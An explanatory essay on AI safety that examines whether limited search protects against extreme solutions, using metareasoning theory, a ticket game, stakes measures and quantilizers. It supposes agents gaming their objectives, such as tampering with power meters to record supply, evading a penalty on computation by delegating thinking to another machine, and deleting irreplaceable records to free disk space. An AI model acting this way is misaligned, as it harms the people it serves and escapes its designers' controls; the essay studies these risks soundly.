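# Stakes for an AI agent and stakes for people: how far an agent searches, and what that means for safety

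## The dispute over limited search and extreme solutions

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses among actions to serve an objective. A chess program's objective is to win the game, and a delivery-route planner's might be to save fuel. Engineers write some objectives down as an explicit score. They mostly do not do this for today's large language models, so anyone who says such a model has an objective is inferring it from the model's behaviour. A plan is one candidate course of action, and an agent's search width is the number of plans it examines before it acts. Because each plan takes time and computing power to work out, no agent of any interest examines them all. It has to stop at some point and use the best plan it has found.

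People who study AI risk disagree about whether limited search makes agents safer. A long-standing worry is that a capable agent will find a plan that scores extremely well on its stated objective but is disastrous by any human standard. Some respond that such plans are hard to find, so an agent with limited resources will settle for something ordinary first. But an agent has reason to search longer when more is at stake for it, so this protection may be weakest when people most need it. Whether it is depends on how much the situations with high stakes for the agent overlap with those with high stakes for people.

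### Extreme solutions

A well-known example of this worry comes from an exchange between two early writers on the subject, Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hibbard suggested giving an AI the goal of making people smile. The system could learn to recognise smiles from photographs, and Hibbard hoped that human happiness would come with the smiles. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough agent with this goal would fill all the space it could ever reach with molecule-sized smiley faces.

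Suppose an agent told to "make people smile" controls an amount of matter M, and each face uses an amount s. It can then make M/s faces. Nothing in the objective fixes s, and halving it doubles the score, so the best-scoring plan shrinks each face to the smallest object that still passes for a smile. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that when a procedure maximises some features of a solution, the unconstrained features tend to end up at extreme values. Yudkowsky calls this pattern edge instantiation, because the top-scoring plan tends to lie at an edge of the space of plans, far from the ordinary cases the designers had in mind. An extreme solution is a plan that scores very high on the stated objective but is far from what the agent's designers meant. Yudkowsky also expects the problem to persist after patching, because if the designers forbid one extreme plan, the best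 remaining plan is likely to lie at some other edge.

Vague wording is only part of the problem. Many things count as smiles, and an agent that picked one at random would nearly always pick an ordinary one. But the agent picks the highest-scoring option it has examined, and the more options it examines, the stranger that choice can be. Yudkowsky accepts this and regards edge instantiation as much less severe for weak agents. He warns that an agent may behave well while its options are few and turn to extreme plans once it can search more widely. Both sides of the dispute therefore agree that search width matters, but they disagree about whether it will stay small.

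### The bounded-search objection

The reassuring answer, set out as an argument, runs as follows.

1. Thinking costs something. Every further plan that an agent examines uses time or computing power.
2. A rational agent stops thinking when a further step is not worth its cost.
3. Extreme solutions are rare among candidate plans.
4. Therefore a rational agent with limited resources will seldom reach an extreme solution.

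The argument is incomplete because an agent that stops searching at some point may not stop early. The conclusion follows only if the agent stops well before it has looked at enough plans to be likely to find a rare one.

It is hard to find all four steps of the argument in one text, and the opening steps are much older than the rest. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, trace these early steps through economics and statistics. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out that real decision-makers have limited time and powers of deliberation, and he studied designs that "satisfice", which means they deliberate until they find an option that meets a preset level of aspiration, then stop. The statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary rationality, which ignores the time and effort that thinking takes, from "type II" rationality, which maximises expected results after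 accounting for them. Russell and Subramanian add that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments, because choosing requires computation, which takes time. They remark that a chess program built to return the ideal move would take perhaps 10^50 times too long.

Simon and Good were not writing about runaway machines, but others have applied their work to AI risk, for example in the comments under *Superintelligence 12* (2014), Katja Grace's post for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One commenter, drawing on Simon, argued that people settle for good enough and that a sensibly designed machine would too. Investors, in the commenter's example, screen out the duds and think harder about the remaining securities rather than estimating the prospects of every one on the market. The commenter wanted the group to drop the "paperclip maximizer",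 the stock example of an AI that turns the world into paperclips. Another participant said that a truly maximising machine would never stop optimising and simulating, and that nobody would pay its electricity bill.

A sceptic in the same thread replied that human minds are messy products of natural selection, whereas someone who builds a mind from scratch and understands what they are doing could successfully give it a single score to maximise. This is a fair reply to the claim that machines will resemble people, but it doesn't answer the argument about the resources that thinking uses, since any mind needs them.

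Academic work comes close to the objection without quite making it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against treating advanced AI systems as maximisers of expected utility, the value of outcomes weighted by their probability. Among other reasons, they cite Camara's (2022) result that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can tractably compute choices that obey the theory's axioms. They also describe most existing AI systems as tools that run a bounded amount of computation and halt when they find an answer or run out of time. But they attribute the safety of these tools to narrow scope, not to the rarity of extreme plans. A route planner has no representation of its own existence, and so no preference for running longer. They remark that analyses of AI systems in terms of limited resources "appear to be neglected", which may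 be why the objection has stayed in comment threads.

The assumption that extreme plans are rare is the weakest step in the objection and the one people most often leave unstated. How rare they are depends on how an agent comes up with plans. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) notes that the chess computer Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second to beat Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5, while Kasparov played at nearly the same level evaluating about three a second. A narrow search can find a very strong move if the searcher knows where to look. Similarly, an agent that has learned to propose high-scoring plans could find an extreme one among its first few candidates, even if it does very little computation. The objection is strongest for an agent that draws plans more or less blindly from a large pool. That case is worth working out, because if limited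 search doesn't prevent extreme plans there, it is unlikely to do so elsewhere.

### What a further step of thinking is worth

Metareasoning is deciding how much to think, and about what, before acting. Its standard theory goes back to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). In a parallel line of work from medical computing, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman's *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* used an "expected value of computation" to control how much effort an agent puts into a problem before it acts, and applied the method in a high-stakes medical domain.

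The central quantity is the value of computation: the expected improvement in the agent's choice, by its own objective, from a further step of thinking, minus the cost of that step. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write it as one formula. With k for the step of thinking, it reads:

VOC(k, b) = E[ maxₐ E(U(a) | b′) − maxₐ E(U(a) | b) ] − cost(k)

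Here b is what the agent believes now, b′ is what it will believe after the step, and U(a) is the value of action a by the agent's objective. The term maxₐ E(U(a) | b) is the expected value of the action that looks best now, and the term with b′ is the expected value of the action that will look best after more thought. The outer E averages over what that thought might turn up, since the agent does not know this in advance. The agent then subtracts the cost of the step. It takes the step with the highest value if that value is positive, and otherwise stops thinking and acts.

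Under this formula, a step has value only if it might change the choice. An agent that will take an umbrella whatever the forecast says gains nothing by checking the forecast.

The formula measures the value of only the next step of thinking, which can be misleading. Callaway and colleagues use a fuller definition, based on Russell and Wefald's, that counts the improvement from a step and all the good thinking that could follow it, minus a penalty for the time and other resources the whole sequence uses. Their example is an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. She can simulate the damage to each city, but she is short of time and each simulation uses some of it. Failing to evacuate a city that the tornado then hits would do great harm, so one reassuring simulation may not be enough to call off an evacuation, while two or more might be. In that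 case, the first simulation alone cannot change her decision, so a manager who reasons one step ahead never runs it. Looking one step ahead gives the right answer when each step of thinking helps less than the one before.

No practical system computes the full quantity. Russell and Subramanian note that working out the best sequence of thoughts is often harder than the original problem. Callaway and colleagues therefore trained a program to estimate the value of a step from quantities that are easy to calculate, such as the gain from deciding right after it and the gain from having perfect information. In a test where the program had to predict one of two outcomes, with at most 29 steps of thinking, it came within 5.19% of the best possible policy at every penalty on thinking they tried. It beat one-step reasoning by 20.3% on average. So a real agent may stop some way from the theoretical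 stopping point, and an agent that reasons crudely may stop too soon. The theory is a better guide to whether effort rises or falls than to the exact amount.

De Sabbata and colleagues went further and built the trade-off into the training of language models. They rewarded written reasoning for raising the model's probability of answering correctly and penalized its length. The trained models produced 23 to 45% fewer tokens (the word fragments in which such models write) with equal or better accuracy. Because the reward measures the benefit of reasoning by the probability of a correct answer, a question from a school science test counts as much as one on which somebody's life depends, if the reasoning helps equally with both. Any claim about what such a model treats as its objective after training is, again, an inference.

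### The ticket game

Megan Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, gives a case simple enough to solve exactly. A machine sells tickets, each bearing a random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. The player may buy as many tickets as she likes, and at the end cashes in only the best one. Buying a ticket stands for examining a plan, and the number on it stands for the plan's score. In Kinniment's version the best possible ticket pays 1. Suppose instead that a ticket numbered x pays S times x, and that each ticket costs c.

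Suppose the best ticket so far has the number m. The next ticket helps only if its number is higher, which happens with probability 1 − m. When it does, the new number lies on average halfway between m and 1, an improvement of (1 − m)/2. The expected gain from one more ticket is therefore

S × (1 − m) × (1 − m)/2 = S(1 − m)²/2.

The player should buy as long as this exceeds c. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number at which she should stop:

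m = 1 − √(2c/S).

One-step reasoning is safe in this game, unlike in the tornado case, because the best number in hand never falls. The expected gain from another ticket therefore never rises, so a ticket that is not worth buying now will not become worth buying later.

The length of the search follows directly. Each ticket beats the threshold with probability √(2c/S), and the average wait for an event of probability p is 1/p draws. On average, then, the player buys √(S/2c) tickets. (If S is less than 2c she should buy none, because the average ticket pays less than it costs.)

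If each ticket costs 1 (c = 1) and the best ticket pays 200, the player stops at the first number above 0.9, after 10 tickets on average. If the best ticket pays 20,000, she stops at the first number above 0.99, after 100 tickets on average. When the top prize is 100 times larger, she therefore buys 10 times as many tickets, and the share of the prize she spends on them falls from 5% to 0.5%.

This player is maximising her winnings after costs. To an observer she looks like one of Simon's satisficers, because she stops as soon as she reaches her level of aspiration. But she calculated that level from the prize and the costs instead of adopting it as a rule, so it changes when the prize does.

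Her chance of ending up with a very unusual ticket rises with her threshold, because the ticket she cashes in is equally likely to lie anywhere between that threshold and 1. If extreme solutions are the one ticket in a thousand numbered above 0.999, she finishes with one 1% of the time when S is 200 and 10% of the time when S is 20,000. When S is 2,000,000, her threshold is 0.999, so she accepts only extreme solutions.

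### A cost on thinking as a safety measure

Kinniment found reason for hope in the game, where a higher price per ticket means a lower threshold. An embedded agent is one whose thinking is itself a physical process in the world it acts on, such as a program running on a chip, so a designer can write an objective that refers to that process and penalises the computing it uses. Kinniment suggested that such an agent would optimise more mildly, finding plans that do well without pursuing the last increments of score, and that it would not need a separate rule telling it to try less hard. Because the agent would still be maximising its own objective, including the penalty, it might also have no reason to remove its mildness later.

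She added a more speculative idea, a small-scale version of the bounded-search objection. Designers will write the charge for computing imperfectly, and the agent may be able to dodge it, for instance by handing its thinking to another machine where nobody counts the computing. Handing off would probably score extremely well on the agent's objective. But the charge still applies at the first step, and the agent takes one of the first actions that is good enough. If the bar is low and many good-enough actions involve no handing off, the agent will probably take one of those. Even a flawed charge could therefore prevent the agent from getting round it.

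Kinniment doubted much of this. A penalty on thinking is hard to specify, because it should cover thinking that the agent delegates to helpers or successors but leave out all the thinking that humans will do in the future. (*soft optimizer*, a reference entry on mild optimisation, describes the related problem that an agent satisfied with good enough may be just as willing to build another agent that maximises.) In practice, the penalty would also apply to the computing needed to carry out a plan, and so favour some plans over others for reasons unrelated to mildness. Kinniment also thought it unclear how the penalty would change a sophisticated agent's thinking, and the result might be neither as simple nor as safe as settling for good enough.

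Kinniment's most serious doubt is about repeated chances to escape the charge. An agent that escapes once no longer has a reason to be mild, and from the next step on it maximises without restraint. If the chance of escape is the same at every step, the agent is certain to escape eventually. At 1% per step, for example, the chance of having escaped is 63% after a hundred steps and more than 99% after five hundred. Partial escapes may also make further escapes more likely, since each one weakens the pressure that prevents the next. Kinniment did not expect any straightforward version of the idea to produce stable mildness in real agents, though she was weakly to moderately positive about the line of research.

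She also mentioned that behaviour could shift sharply if the agent's view of the possible rewards changed. This points to the main difficulty for the bounded-search objection. Penalizing thinking raises c, but the length of the search depends on both c and S.

### The reply from stakes

If the cost of thinking stays fixed while more depends on the choice, the search in the ticket game grows with the square root of S. In the general formula, multiplying every value U by a hundred multiplies the expected improvement from a step of thinking by a hundred and leaves the cost unchanged. With a large enough multiplier, every step that has any chance of improving the choice becomes worth taking. The reply from stakes is that agents with limited resources search further when the stakes are high, so limited search fails to protect people where they most need it.

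If this is right, it is a mistake to treat search width as a fixed trait of an agent. Watching an agent settle for ordinary plans on a thousand small errands shows only what it does when little depends on the outcome. The rarity of extreme plans is not reassuring either, because rarity only affects how long the agent has to search to find one, and high stakes are a reason to search for a long time.

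The reply applies only to agents that can vary their effort and do so roughly as the theory recommends. If a designer imposes a hard cap on computing that the agent cannot lift, raising S beyond a certain point makes no difference. A ticket buyer limited to 29 tickets, the number of steps in Callaway and colleagues' test, has about a 3% chance of ever seeing a number above 0.999, whether the prize is twenty thousand or twenty billion. Urgency can also limit search, which depends on the ratio of S to c. In an emergency, c may rise along with S because delay does more harm, as it does for the manager with a tornado on the way. An agent in her position may face enormous stakes and still think briefly.

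The reply from stakes depends on an assumption that is easy to miss because "stakes" has two meanings here. The S in the formula measures how much the choice changes the outcome by the agent's own objective. For the people who "most need" protection, the stakes are how much the choice changes the outcome for human interests. The reply shows that an agent will search hard when the matter is important to the agent. But its conclusion that the protection fails in the cases most dangerous for people also assumes, without argument, that what is high-stakes for the agent is high-stakes for people.

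That could be false in two ways. An agent might do something ruinous for people as a minor step in an errand, with little thought because the step matters little to its own objective. Then long search plays no part in the damage, and more thought might even have helped. Or an agent might put great effort into a task that people regard as trivial, and find an extreme solution where nobody was watching.

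## What high stakes means, for the agent and for people

To compare the stakes for an agent with the stakes for people, we need a way to measure them, and researchers use several. One is the range, the difference in value between the best option and the worst. Another is the gap in value between the best option and the runner-up. A third is the expected gain from changing one's mind, which is how much better the agent can expect to do if it thinks further before it acts. These measures can differ greatly in the same situation, and only the expected gain gives an agent a reason to search.

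### Range, gap and gain

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, used the range. They had one program teach another to play a game, and they limited how often the teacher could step in, so it had to save its advice for the moments that mattered. The teacher had already learned an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. Torrey and Taylor defined the importance of a situation, a measure they credit to earlier work by Clouse, as

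I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

If every action leads to the same reward, the importance is zero. In Pac-Man, most moves hardly matter, so importance is usually low, but it peaks occasionally when one wrong move can let a ghost catch the player and end the game.

A teacher can use the range to see where a mistake would be serious, but it is a poor guide to how hard the player should think. Suppose that for a driver on a cliff road, staying on the road is worth 0 and driving over the edge is worth −1,000,000, so the range is a million. She has no reason to deliberate, because she already knows which is better and further thought would not change her mind. The gap between her best two options is no more help. With only these two options, it is also a million. If she could also keep an inch further to the left, the gap would fall almost to nothing, and she would still have no reason to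 deliberate.

The driver's expected gain from thinking is the chance that it changes her choice, multiplied by the average improvement when it does. This is the value of computation before the agent deducts anything for the computing itself. Her chance of changing her choice is practically zero. Even with a one-in-a-billion chance that she had misread the road and that a moment's thought would reveal it, that thought would be worth only a thousandth of a unit, despite the million at stake.

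Torrey and Taylor make the same point about teaching. Advice about an important move doesn't help a student who would have made the right move anyway. So in one of their methods, the student announces its intended move, and the teacher gives advice only if the situation is important and the move is wrong.

In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand explains why the gap is a poor guide whether it is large or small. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions and its estimate of each one's value is off by at most ε. If the true gap is larger than 2ε, the agent already picks the better action, so better estimates would change nothing. If the gap is smaller, the agent may pick the wrong action, but it loses no more than the gap. With errors of up to 5 points, for example, the agent chooses correctly at a gap of 12 and can lose at most 8 at a gap of 8. Better estimates can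 therefore improve a single choice by at most 2ε. The same limit holds with many actions, however bad the worst one is. In Farahmand's test problem, a chain of 500 states, the loss from wrong choices shrank roughly as the 1.85th power of the error in the estimates, so the agent chose almost perfectly while its estimates were still well off.

An agent gains most from thinking when it rates several options as close in value but is very unsure of those ratings. This may not happen often. In *CARL* (2025), researchers returned web-browsing agents to single points in their runs and had them choose again, then follow their most probable action at every later step. At more than half of these points, the new choice made almost no difference to the final reward. At about a tenth, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4. This spread is closer to the gain from thinking than to the range of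 possible outcomes, because the alternatives come from the agent's own tendencies, so a disastrous action that the agent never takes doesn't affect it. It misses cases where the agent is confidently wrong, because the agent would repeat the same bad choice each time. But the researchers also found that the agents were more undecided at the points that mattered more, which suggests that extra thought there could change the choice.

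The gain from thinking depends on what the agent already knows, so two agents in the same situation can have very different reasons to think. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a driving instructor who tells a student to watch out as the car approaches an obstacle, without saying what to do. The warning is useful because some options are much better than others and the student may not know which is best, whereas an experienced driver facing the same options would already know.

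### Stakes that no choice affects

Philosophers have examined stakes closely because some of them hold that a person needs stronger evidence to know something when more depends on it. Worsnip (2015), in *Two Kinds of Stakes*, separates what is at stake in whether a claim is true from what is at stake in whether someone believes it or relies on it. The two differ in an example from Baumann's *What's a(t) stake?*, in which a tornado may hit his house and nobody can do anything about it. He calculates the event-stakes by multiplying the difference in value between a miss and a hit by the probability of a hit. For a house worth 300,000 and a 1% chance, that comes to 3,000. But all his options lead to the same result, so the range across them is zero, and so is the gain from thinking. The emergency manager deciding which cities to evacuate faces the same kind of storm, but she has a great deal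 to think about because her options lead to different results.

For questions about search, the range must therefore compare the options with one another in the world as it is, and leave out the difference between good luck and bad. The same applies to an example that Baumann discusses from *Knowledge, practical adequacy and stakes* (Anderson and Hawthorne, 2019). Someone chooses between two envelopes, knowing that they hold equal sums but not whether each holds 1 dollar or 1,000. She may care a lot about which sum she gets, but she has no reason to spend time on the choice.

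Baumann also describes a traveller at a fork where one road leads to heaven and the other to hell, and she has no idea which is which. He calls the stakes of her action very low, because the gap in expected value between the two roads is zero. But suppose heaven is worth 1,000 and hell −1,000, and she has an unread map in her bag. Choosing blindly is worth 0 on average and choosing with the map is worth 1,000, so reading the map gains her 1,000. If she has no map and no other way to find out which road is which, thinking gains her nothing.

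In *How Much is at Stake for the Pragmatic Encroacher* (2017), the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell uses decision theory to derive a different measure. Compared with the alternative action, acting on a claim brings a loss if the claim is false and a gain if it is true. He defines the stakes as the loss divided by the gain. If this ratio is R, acting on the claim is rational when its probability is at least R/(1 + R).

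His example is a customer who wonders on Friday whether to queue at the bank or come back on Saturday, when it might be closed. Suppose a long queue on Friday is a loss of 10, a short queue on Saturday is no loss, and a wasted trip on Saturday is a loss of 15. If she relies on the bank being open and is wrong, she is 5 worse off than if she had queued on Friday; if she is right, she is 10 better off. The ratio of possible loss to possible gain is 0.5, so a one-in-three chance that the bank is open is enough. If the wasted trip also means that an important cheque bounces, bringing the total loss to 1,000, the ratio is 990 to 10, and she needs to be 99% sure.

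The ratio is a sensible guide to how sure one must be before acting. It doesn't show how much effort an agent should spend on becoming surer because, as Russell points out, it ignores absolute size. If someone must choose between two boxes, one empty and one holding £1, looking inside first gains them 50p on average. If the prize is £1,000, looking gains them £500 on average. The ratio is 1 in both cases, even though searching is worth a thousand times as much in the second.

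In the cases below, the range is how far apart the options really are, and the gap is how far apart they look to the agent.

| Situation | Range | Gap | Expected gain from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff road, with the choice to stay on it or drive off | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Tornado that no option affects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fork between heaven and hell, with a map | 2,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
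| The same fork, with no way to find out | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| £1 in one of two boxes, with a chance to look | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| £1,000 in one of two boxes, with a chance to look | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |

In every row the gain is no larger than the range. This is true in general, because thinking can at most move an agent from its worst option to its best. A rational agent will therefore not search for long when the range is small. Even when the range is large, it will do so only if it is unsure and can find out more.

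### Measuring stakes for people

People affected by an agent's choice are like a passenger on the cliff road. The driver has nothing to think about, but the passenger still has a million at stake in what the driver does. People outside an agent usually cannot tell which option it will take, so the range, measured by human interests, is the natural way to express what they could lose.

Paul Christiano, who works on aligning AI systems with human intentions, bases his definition of a low-stakes setting in *low stakes alignment* on this kind of range. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, and only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts to behave badly in such a setting, its developers can correct it before anything irreversibly bad happens.

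In the formal version, U(y) is the expected value to people if the system produces output y now and behaves well at every later step. U can differ between outputs by at most ρ, and developers can train the system on what it has just done only after a delay of k decisions. Over T decisions, Christiano's goal is for the total value to fall short of what a well-aligned system would have achieved by at most ρk√T, up to a constant factor. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, that allows a shortfall of 10,000 over ten thousand decisions. This is 1 per decision, the same as ρ, so the guarantee gives no protection. Over a million decisions it allows 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. The guarantee is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before it is retrained, is small compared with everything at stake.

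Because U is calculated assuming good behaviour from the next step on, ρ leaves out whatever a well-behaved system could later fix. For example, deleting a file barely affects ρ if there is a backup, but counts in full otherwise. ρ therefore reflects both how large an action's effects are and whether people can reverse them.

A situation can be unsafe even when each decision in it is low-stakes. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change must happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. An AI could still cause great trouble there if people did not understand what the steps added up to.

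### Irreversibility and scale

An action is irreversible if its effects are impossible or very hard to undo. Its scale depends on how many people it affects and how much it harms each of them. Either can occur without the other. A mistaken announcement may briefly inconvenience a million people, while the loss of one family's only photographs is permanent but small in scale.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the development of natural land to show why irreversibility deserves separate treatment. Suppose damming a valley is worth 12. Leaving it alone will turn out to be worth either 20 or 0, with equal chances, and the owner will learn which in a year. Preserving the valley for good is worth 10 on average, which is less than damming it now. But the owner can also wait, then keep the valley if it is worth 20 and dam it if it is worth nothing. That averages 16, less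 any loss from the delay. If the owner could remove the dam for free, building at once would keep the choice open. Because nobody can restore the valley, building at once gives up as much as 4.

That 4 is again an expected gain from changing one's mind, but here the change would come from next year's news rather than from further thought. The gain depends on whose values are used to calculate it. For an agent that cares only about electricity, the undammed valley is worth 0 whatever the news is, so the agent gains nothing by waiting and has no reason of its own to treat the dam as a serious decision.

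*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that act through software, sorting their actions by what it takes to undo them. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file can be exactly undone by deleting it. The paper calls sending an email or booking a ticket compensable, because the agent can't exactly undo either one but can send a correction or cancel the ticket for a fee. Settling a payment, or deleting data that exists nowhere else, is irreversible. Once an agent has taken an irreversible step that conflicts with what its user turns out to want, even a better planner could not fully satisfy the user.

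Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. They say a full restoration requires a complete record of the earlier state, that whoever is acting already has the authority to restore it, and that no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The last condition matters because deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it. They applied the classes to 536 software tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that affect the outside world, they labelled 115 irreversible.

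These labels are drafts, and they are unreliable. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of them, largely by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. That author agreed with only 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo. The differences came partly from assumptions about whether outsiders would notice the change and who could carry out the recovery. These are disagreements about who is affected, so anyone who calls an action irreversible should say for whom it is irreversible.

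Undoing an agent's action can restore the starting state exactly and still cause someone a loss that is irreversible without another copy. Waghmare and Sufi's experiments show this in an ordinary office task. An agent edits a document, a colleague adds a paragraph, and someone then undoes the agent's edit by restoring the saved copy. In all four test files, this brought back the original text exactly and erased the colleague's work. Similarly, when they removed a table that the agent had created in a database, the database looked just as it had at the start, but a row that someone else had added was gone. An agent can also lose something when people don't. If people switch off a chess program mid-game and start it afresh the next morning, they lose nothing, but the program has permanently lost that game as its own objective measures it.

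### Four combinations

The range, taken once by the agent's objective and once by human interests, gives four kinds of situation.

| | Little at stake for people | Much at stake for people |
|---|---|---|
| **Little at stake for the agent** | Naming a temporary file | Freeing disk space by deleting a folder that holds a town's only land records |
| **Much at stake for the agent** | Winning a chess game that nobody is watching | Running a power grid, for an agent that scores points for every hour of supply |

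For an agent built on a language model, the choice between the upper and lower row is itself an inference from behaviour.

The reply from stakes concerns the bottom right corner, where stakes are high for both the agent and people, but that doesn't settle whether a long search is good or bad for people. The range measures how much better the best outcome is than the worst, but not which outcome each side wants. Two players in a chess final have the same amount at stake but want opposite results, so the harder one thinks, the worse it is for the other. If the agent and the people want the same outcome, a wide search finds plans that serve both.

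Many cases are likely to fall in between, because an agent and its users can agree about nearly every plan and disagree about a few. An agent that scores points for each hour of recorded power supply and the residents it serves will both prefer repaired lines to broken ones, but they will disagree about tampering with the meters to record supply during a blackout. If such plans score higher than any honest plan, the agent and the residents will seem to want the same thing until the agent finds one.

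### Why matching stakes increase the harm

The following calculation extends Kinniment's ticket game to put numbers on this, and is not one of her results. If the top prize is S and each ticket costs c, the player stops at the first score above 1 − √(2c/S), which takes √(S/2c) tickets on average.

Now let a share p of all plans be harmful to people, and let all of them score above the threshold. The agent picks at random from a band of width √(2c/S) at the top of the scores, and harmful plans fill p of that band. The chance that it ends up with a harmful plan is therefore

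p ÷ √(2c/S) = p√(S/2c),

which is simply p times the average number of tickets it buys.

Suppose p = 1/10,000 and c = 1. The agent averages 10 tickets at S = 200 and chooses a harmful plan one time in 1,000. At S = 20,000 it averages 100 tickets and chooses a harmful plan one time in 100. Suppose also that the agent faces one situation at each value of S, and that a harmful plan causes people a loss of 1 in one situation and 1,000,000 in the other. The total expected harm depends on which loss goes with which S. The last row is for an agent that averages 55 tickets in both situations, whatever the prize.

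| Arrangement | Harm where S = 200 | Harm where S = 20,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger S with the larger loss | 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 | 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Larger S with the smaller loss | 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | about 1,000 |
| 55 tickets in each | 0.0055 × the loss | 0.0055 × the loss | about 5,500 |

The agent buys 110 tickets in each of the three rows, so it does the same amount of searching, but the harm varies tenfold. When the stakes match, the agent searches most where a bad find would harm people most, which adds 4,500 to the harm under even effort. When the stakes are crossed, it searches most where a bad find would do people almost no harm, which reduces the harm by 4,500.

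If the loss to people rises in proportion to the stakes, S, the expected harm rises as S to the power 1.5. When both the agent and people have a hundred times more at stake, the expected harm is a thousand times greater, because people have a hundred times more to lose and the agent's longer search multiplies the expected harm by another ten.

The table covers only harm, but people may also benefit when an agent does well. Suppose that they value the agent's winnings as much as it does. With S at 20,000, searching to 100 tickets instead of 10 raises the average payoff from 19,000 to 19,900, a net gain of 810 after the cost of the 90 extra tickets. If a harmful plan causes people a loss of a million, the same extra search adds 9,000 in expected harm, which outweighs that gain. If the loss is 10,000, it adds only 90, and the longer search is worthwhile. So even when people share the agent's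 goal, whether they should want it to search for longer depends on how bad the rare harmful plans are.

These results depend mostly on the assumption that harmful plans lie at the top of the ranking. If harmful plans are spread evenly over all scores, the agent picks one with probability p however long it searches, and the total is about 100 in every row. If they all lie between 0.9 and 0.99, the agent with little at stake can still stop at one, but the agent with much at stake never does, because its threshold is 0.99. Expected harm then falls to 0.001 if the stakes are matched, but stays at 1,000 if they are crossed. The calculation therefore supports the reply from stakes only for extreme solutions. Where the harm comes from mediocre plans that a little more thought would have ruled out, it supports the opposite conclusion.

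The other assumptions matter less, but any of them could be false. The formula assumes that the agent draws plans blindly, one at a time, that each draw uses the same resources in both situations, and that harm to people does not affect the agent's score. It also assumes that the share of harmful plans is the same in both situations, and that the loss from a harmful plan stays the same however far the agent searches, although plans that turn up only after a long search might well be worse. The formula's result stops rising once the agent accepts only harmful plans, which happens when S reaches 200 million if the harmful plans are exactly the top-scoring ten-thousandth.

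### Quantilizers

The ticket player resembles a quantilizer, an agent that the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor designed to avoid extreme solutions. A quantilizer generates plans in some ordinary way, such as copying what people usually do, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top share q instead of choosing the highest-scoring plan. If q is 0.1, it picks a random plan from the best tenth.

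Under Taylor's bound, the expected harm from a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from picking a plan at random in the ordinary way. If q is 1/10, the quantilizer picks only from the top tenth of plans, so each of those plans becomes ten times as likely as under ordinary random picking. In the worst case, every harmful plan is in the top tenth, and the expected harm rises tenfold. The bound holds even if the designers don't know which plans are harmful or how they cause harm.

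The ticket player also chooses at random from a top share q of plans, where q is √(2c/S). Her q falls from 0.1 to 0.01 as the prize S goes from 200 to 20,000, and to 0.001 at a prize of 2,000,000. If a harmful plan costs a million, a single ticket picked at random has an expected harm of 100, and Taylor's bound allows an expected harm of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 at these three prizes. The first two figures are exactly the totals in the table, because the calculation assumed the worst case that the bound permits. An agent that stops searching when it is no longer worth the cost is therefore a kind of quantilizer, but its q depends on its own stakes, whereas Taylor's designers pick q once and a larger prize does not change it.

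## Much at stake for people, little for the agent

The ticket player buys few tickets when the prize is small. Likewise, an agent with little at stake carries out one of the first plans that works, even if people have a great deal at stake. For example, when an agent needs disk space, the folder that holds a town's only land records matters no more for that purpose than old log files.

### What the objective leaves out

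Suppose the agent earns 10 points for freeing ten gigabytes, and folders A and B are both big enough. It could look inside A before deleting it, at a cost of 0.01 points' worth of time. Before it looks, its best action is worth 10. If it looks and finds log files, its best action is still worth 10. If it finds the land records, deleting A is again worth 10, because the objective counts gigabytes and nothing else. The value of computation is therefore

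10 − 10 − 0.01 = −0.01,

which is just minus the cost of looking. The chance that A holds the records does not appear in this sum, and neither does the town's loss. A rational agent never looks, even if the loss to the town is a million times larger. Faster hardware does not change this, because a lower cost only brings the value closer to zero from below.

The agent does have a reason to look if the loss would affect something it values. Suppose the user rates the agent's work afterwards, and the agent loses 5 points for a bad rating. If there is a 10% chance that A holds something the user needs, and a 20% chance that the user notices the loss before giving the rating, then looking (and deleting B if necessary) saves the agent 0.1 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.1 points on average. That is ten times what it loses by looking, so it looks. But this calculation also leaves out how much people would lose. The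 agent takes more care over a shopping list that the user will miss within the hour than over land records that nobody will open until a boundary dispute next year.

So far, the agent only neglects what its objective omits. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell makes the stronger claim that unconstrained features tend to end up at extreme values. It is not obvious why this should be true, since an agent whose objective omits a feature might leave it alone.

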